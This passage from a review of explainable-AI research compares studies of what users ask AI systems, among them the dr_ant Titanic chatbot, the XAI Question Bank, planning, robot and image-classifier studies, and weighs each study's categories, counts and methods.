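The robot study gives an idea of what such a check can find. One researcher sorted all the questions into twelve categories, and a second person then sorted a sample of 96, eight from each category. They agreed on 79%. Some of that agreement would occur by chance, and a statistic called Cohen's kappa corrects for it:

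κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

With eight questions from each of twelve categories, chance agreement is one in twelve, or 8.3%, so kappa is about 0.77. This is conventionally called "substantial" agreement, but the two readers still disagreed on about one question in five. Some of the disputed questions were ambiguous. For example, a person who asks whether a robot can tell them if they are low on forks may be asking about the robot's abilities or about the forks.

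dr_ant's users could be just as ambiguous. Someone who types "who survived?" may be asking about the passenger records, which would be data exploration, or about the people to whom the model gives the best chance. Kuźba and Biecek had the rest of each conversation to help them, which the readers of isolated questions about robots did not, so their agreement might have been better than 79%. But even a very low rate of disagreement would be enough to reverse an order that rests on 73 conversations against 72. It would be unlikely to move "why" or "what if" far down the table.

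Kuźba and Biecek say that they defined the list of types based on the collected dialogues, yet two of the twelve types, plot interaction and similar observations, never occurred in the 621 conversations they analysed. These two must have come from somewhere else, perhaps from the earlier conversations or from the authors' knowledge of the field. Including them was useful because it shows that the authors looked for such questions and found none, but it also means that the list partly reflects what researchers expected people to ask, which Kuźba and Biecek had set out to avoid. Wachowiak and colleagues, by contrast, started with no predefined categories and built theirs from the questions.

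Rereading the conversations could settle most of these doubts. A second reader could re-sort the questions, count how many times people asked each one, and check what happened in the at least 253 conversations with no listed type. Wachowiak and colleagues published their questions and analysis code, so anyone can recheck the robot data. Kuźba and Biecek published the chatbot's code but apparently not the dialogues, so the table of counts is the main evidence of what people asked dr_ant.

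## How the findings compare with other studies of users' questions

Researchers can ask the people who design AI systems what users want to know, watch users at work, or show people what a system does and have them write questions. These methods produce different rankings of the questions. "Why" questions rank first in some studies, as they narrowly did with dr_ant, and much lower in others.

### The XAI Question Bank

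Liao, Gruen and Miller (2020), in *Questioning the AI*, began by listing the kinds of explanation that existing methods could produce. They worked out which questions each kind answers, then added questions about a system's data, output and performance. The result was the XAI Question Bank, a list of typical user questions in nine categories. The table shows dr_ant's query types beside these categories, with the number of conversations in brackets. Neither paper makes this comparison, so the matches are a matter of judgement.

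| Category in the bank | What the user wants to know | dr_ant's query types |
|---|---|---|
| Input | What data the model learned from | Data exploration (54), in part |
| Output | What the system produces and how to use it | None |
| Performance | How accurate the model is | Model-related (14), in part |
| How | How the model works overall | Feature importance (31), if global; model-related, in part |
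| Why | Why it made this prediction | Why (73); feature importance, if local; similar observations (0), loosely |
| Why not | Why it didn't make a different one | Contrastive (1) |
| What if | What it would predict if something changed | What-if (72); class comparison (22) |
| How to be that | What change would produce a different prediction | How to improve (24) |
| How to still be this | What changes would leave the prediction as it is | None |
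| No category | | What do you know about me (57); who has the best score (20); plot interaction (0) |

"What do you know about me" was dr_ant's third most common question type, but it fits no category in the bank. The Input category covers the data used to train the model, while this question is about the details the chatbot holds on one person. Data exploration fits only partly. Someone who asks whether the dataset is imbalanced may be judging the model, but someone who asks how many women survived may just be curious about the Titanic. The Output row is empty because nobody had to do anything with dr_ant's predictions.

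Liao and her co-authors then interviewed 20 design practitioners at IBM about the questions that users of their products asked or might ask. They collected 170 questions, 124 of which fit the nine categories. They set aside 22 of the other 46 that made sense only for one product. From the remaining 24, they identified five more kinds of question, including how a system changes over time and what a technical term means.

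Two of dr_ant's results recur here. The designers often ranked "why" questions at the top, and these came up for every product. They repeatedly ranked questions about performance at the bottom, especially for users without an AI background and for less critical decisions. Few of dr_ant's users asked about accuracy either. Most would have understood the answer, so the low stakes may be a better explanation than a lack of knowledge.

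Only three of the designers' 170 questions were about hypothetical changes, whereas these "what if" questions nearly tied for first place among those put to dr_ant. Liao and colleagues note that few commercial products offered this kind of explanation at the time, and that people may start to want it once they know it exists. dr_ant did offer it, which strengthens the suspicion that people asked it more what-if questions because it could answer them.

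The interviews are second-hand evidence, because designers at one company, working mostly on products for high-stakes decisions, reported what they thought users wanted. The question bank also started from existing methods, the habit Kuźba and Biecek had complained about.

### Questions missing from the bank

Sipos, Schäfer and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying Explanation Needs of End-users*, compared the bank with what users said while working. Twelve art historians each thought aloud for about 25 minutes while using imgs.ai, which searches museum collections for similar images, on a task from their own research. The researchers did not encourage them to talk about explanations. Three of the researchers then independently matched the transcripts to the bank's 49 questions and discussed each disagreement until they agreed.

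They found 11 questions that were not in the question bank. Four were about the output, such as which museum a recommended painting came from. Two were about the interface (what the system allows a user to do and what a particular button does), and the researchers created a new category for them. Participants also asked who had made the tool and whether it learned from their use of it.

The interface category covers "plot interaction", a type of question that Kuźba and Biecek looked for but never saw. The art historians had many on-screen settings to work out, while dr_ant's users had little more than a text box. But even the extended bank doesn't properly cover "What do you know about me?". The closest new question is whether the system learns from the user's behaviour, which is a different concern.

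Sipos and colleagues also had trouble telling some of the bank's questions apart. They often matched the same remark to both "How does the system make predictions?" and "What is the system's overall logic?" Three researchers needed long discussions to match remarks to the bank's questions, so the matches in the table above can't be exact either. Their study shows that people have these additional questions, but it doesn't rank them by frequency.

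### Why contrastive questions were so rare

Many theories of explanation hold that a person who asks why something happened wants to know why it happened rather than something else. Philosophers call the alternative the foil. Krarup, Krivic and colleagues (2021), in *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions*, illustrate this with the bank robber Willie Sutton. When someone asked why he robbed banks, he replied, "That's where the money is." His answer explains why he robbed banks rather than other places, but not why he robbed anything.

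Krarup and his co-authors studied questions about plans, meaning sequences of actions that software has chosen to reach a goal. They showed 15 people plans from three settings and collected 168 questions, of which 157 were "why" questions, 6 "what" and 5 "how". They classed 151 of the 168 (89.9%) as contrastive questions about a particular decision in the plan. In the Titanic study, contrastive questions appeared in one of 621 conversations.

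Much of this gap comes from how the studies define a contrastive question. The largest group in the planning study, with 75 questions, has the form "Why is action A used in the plan, rather than not being used?" A person can ask this by typing "Why did it do A?", and the researchers' formal wording adds the alternative. Kuźba and Biecek counted a question as contrastive only if it asked why two passengers got different predictions. They put "why is my chance so low?" under "why", although the person asking presumably expected a higher number. By the planning researchers' standard, many of the 73 conversations with a "why" question would count as contrastive.

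The robot study by Wachowiak and colleagues used a definition between these two, counting why-questions that named an alternative, such as "Why did you decide to pick an orange and not any other fruit?" These made up 28% of the why-questions, or about 53 of all 1,893 questions (just under 3%). People may often have an alternative in mind but seldom state it.

The situation also affects what people ask. A plan is a series of visible choices, and a viewer can easily think of an alternative at each step. Krarup and colleagues argue that people need explanations when a plan doesn't match what they expected, but few people have a firm expectation of the survival probability a random forest should assign to a Titanic passenger.

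A conversation also lets people build a contrast in stages. dr_ant's users would get one prediction and then ask "what about Jack?", which Kuźba and Biecek saw more often than questions that stated the contrast explicitly. Similarly, when one IBM designer's software gave a garment's boot cut as the reason it wouldn't sell, she wanted to know whether a skinny cut would have made a difference. Her question was a "why not" phrased as a "what if". Most of the Titanic users' interest in contrasts may therefore have been counted as what-if questions.

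### Questions for household robots

In the robot study, the largest of these collections, the most common questions were about the details of what the robot had done (21.4%), such as which ingredients it put in a salad. Next came questions about the robot's capabilities (12.6%) and about how well the task went (10.7%). Why-questions made up 9.8%, and only questions about the robot's beliefs and feelings were rated less important.

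Hypothetical questions were more common. Wachowiak and colleagues divided their 12 categories into 70 subcategories, and "what if" was the seventh most common subcategory, with 77 questions, compared with 87 for the plain "why did you". It belongs to the category about potential problems, which participants rated as the most important. People outside the Titanic study therefore also asked what-if questions, even though they had not seen a chatbot that specialised in answering them. The questions differ in purpose, though. Someone who asks what happens if the robot drops a piece of clothing wants to know whether it can handle that, while someone who asks dr_ant about first class wants to see another prediction.

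The 10.7% for assessments is compatible with the lack of interest in performance elsewhere, because these questions are about a particular job. The answer to "Is it cooked enough to be safe to eat?" has obvious consequences for the person asking, while an average accuracy figure has fewer. A prediction about an imaginary passenger on the Titanic can't be checked against a real outcome.

The instructions probably affected the mix of questions. For each scenario, participants had to write two questions that were directly related to what they had seen and required the robot to explain its behaviour. They then had to write two more that went beyond the scenario, which invited them to ask what else the robot could do. dr_ant's users had no quota and could leave once they had seen their chances. A quota gets questions from people who would otherwise have asked nothing, which makes a collection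 more varied but doesn't show what they would have asked unprompted.

Novices and experienced participants also asked different mixes of questions. Individuals varied in how important they thought their questions were, typically by 0.58 points on the five-point scale, which is more than the 0.43 points that separated questions about potential problems from why-questions.

### When people already have an explanation

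dr_ant's users began with a prediction and could ask for an explanation. In the study described in *Conversational Explanations*, people began with the explanation. They saw how an image classifier had labelled a picture, together with the output of a method such as SHAP that marked the parts of the picture that mattered, and then discussed it with a chatbot. They came from fields such as business, psychology and biology, and none had worked on explainable AI.

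Of their 358 questions, 168 (47%) were about the explanation shown, such as what the colours in a SHAP picture represent. Another 103 (29%) went beyond it, such as questions about the method's limitations or requests for an explanation of a different prediction. The rest were the questions about general concepts described in the previous section.

Kuźba and Biecek have no query type for questions about what a chart means. Most of their users worked with data and could presumably read a Break Down plot without help. The people discussing image classifiers also had a practical reason to ask, because they had just tried to pick the most accurate of three models using only such explanations. If members of the public had used dr_ant, questions about its charts might well have been among the most common.

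The table shows how much the studies differed in their participants and in what prompted the questions.

| Study | Who asked | What prompted the questions | Most prominent questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kuźba and Biecek | Mostly data scientists and R users | A survival prediction in an open chat | Why, what if |
| Liao and colleagues | Designers, on behalf of users | Interviews about AI products | Why |
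| Krarup and colleagues | 15 study participants | Plans made by software | Why |
| Wachowiak and colleagues | 100 people recruited online | Videos and reports of robots, with a quota | Details of what the robot did |
| *Conversational Explanations* | 40 people without AI expertise | An explanation of a prediction | What the explanation means |

Most of the rows fit the pattern in the robot study, where people asked for details that a written report had left out. Someone looking at an unfamiliar chart lacks an explanation of what it means. This is only a plausible reading, because the studies differ in too many ways for a comparison to separate the effects of task, prompt and audience. An experiment could separate them by showing similar people the same prediction, some with an explanation and some without, and recording what they ask.

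Because users' questions vary, no single list will suit every product. In *Question-Driven Design Process for Explainable AI User Experiences*, Liao, Pribić and colleagues (2021) therefore advise product teams to collect questions from their own users first, using the question bank as an aid, and then choose explanation methods that answer them.

### Putting explanations in sequence

The answer to one question often raises another. In *The Grammar of Interactive Explanatory Model Analysis*, Baniecki, Parzych and Biecek (2020) set out rules for which explanation can usefully follow which. The paper comes from the same Warsaw group as dr_ant but cites the Titanic study only in passing. Baniecki and colleagues based the rules on a classification of explanation methods and their group's experience of analysing models, and do not present them as a result of the dialogues.

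They classify each explanation by its subject (the data, the whole model or a single case) and by its form. An explanation can show the contributions of different variables, the effect of changing one variable, or the distribution of a variable's values. The rules connect explanations that complement each other. After a Ceteris Paribus profile, for example, the user might look at a histogram of the same variable or its partial-dependence profile.

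The paper illustrates this with a model that estimates the market value of footballers and puts Cristiano Ronaldo at €38 million. A Break Down plot or SHAP shows which attributes matter most for him and that his age lowers the estimate. A Ceteris Paribus profile shows what the model would predict if he were younger. A histogram shows that few players in the data are as old as he is, so the model may be unreliable near his age. Finally, a partial-dependence profile shows that age lowers the predicted value of other players too. dr_ant could have produced the plots about Ronaldo, but not the histogram or the partial-dependence profile.

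Baniecki and colleagues tested the value of combining explanations on 30 people, mostly students with some machine learning experience. The participants judged whether a random forest had correctly predicted kidney injury in 12 hospital patients with COVID-19. The model was wrong about six of them. Participants answered three times for each patient, with more explanations on the screen each time.

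| Explanations on the screen | Correct answers | "Definitely" yes or no | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Break Down plot | 52.2% | 23.1% | 12.8% |
| Plus a Ceteris Paribus profile of the top variable | 63.6% | 29.4% | not given |
| Plus Shapley values and another profile | 65.8% | 35.3% | 5.2% |

The improvements between the first and last screens were statistically significant. Accuracy rose partly because fewer people answered "I don't know", which counted as incorrect. Among those who gave a definite or tentative answer, accuracy rose from about 60% to 69%, so the additional explanations apparently also improved people's judgements. Almost all of the gain came with the first Ceteris Paribus profile. For one patient, the final screen made people less accurate, with correct answers falling from 53% to 33%.

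The experiment had no comparison group that looked at the same Break Down plot three times, so some of the improvement may have come from having longer to think. Participants also saw the explanations in a fixed order and could not choose what to look at next. The results therefore support showing several explanations, but they aren't evidence that the grammar's sequences match the questions people want to ask. Of the 21 participants who commented on possible drawbacks, 15 mentioned having too much to analyse.

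### Suggesting questions

*Exploring Plan Space through Conversation* (Fouilhé, Eifler and colleagues, 2026) describes a pilot study of a planning system. Users without expertise often struggled to formulate questions, so they requested few explanations and asked only a narrow range of questions. A chatbot that waits for questions is of little use to such users. Difficulty formulating questions could also account for some of the 253 or more Titanic conversations that contained no question of any listed type.

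Their remedy was a language model that suggests one to three relevant questions, shown as buttons, based on the current plan. In the main study, 131 people planned an afternoon for a family that did not have time for every activity. Sixty-six used the new system and could click on a suggestion or type freely, while 65 chose from fixed question templates. The first group asked 1,679 questions and took 61.7% of them from the suggestions.

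People who used the new system rated the explanations as more helpful than the template group did, but their plans were not significantly better. The average score was 20.8 out of 27 with the new system and 20.5 with the templates. Since the systems also differed in how they answered, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the suggestions.

The suggestions also changed what people asked. Users of the new system relied heavily on questions about whether a goal was possible, which Fouilhé and colleagues think may be because the software often suggested a question about fitting in more goals. Suggestions can help people who don't know what to ask, but they make the counts a poor guide to what people would have asked by themselves. dr_ant's "What do you know about me?" button had the same problem on a smaller scale.
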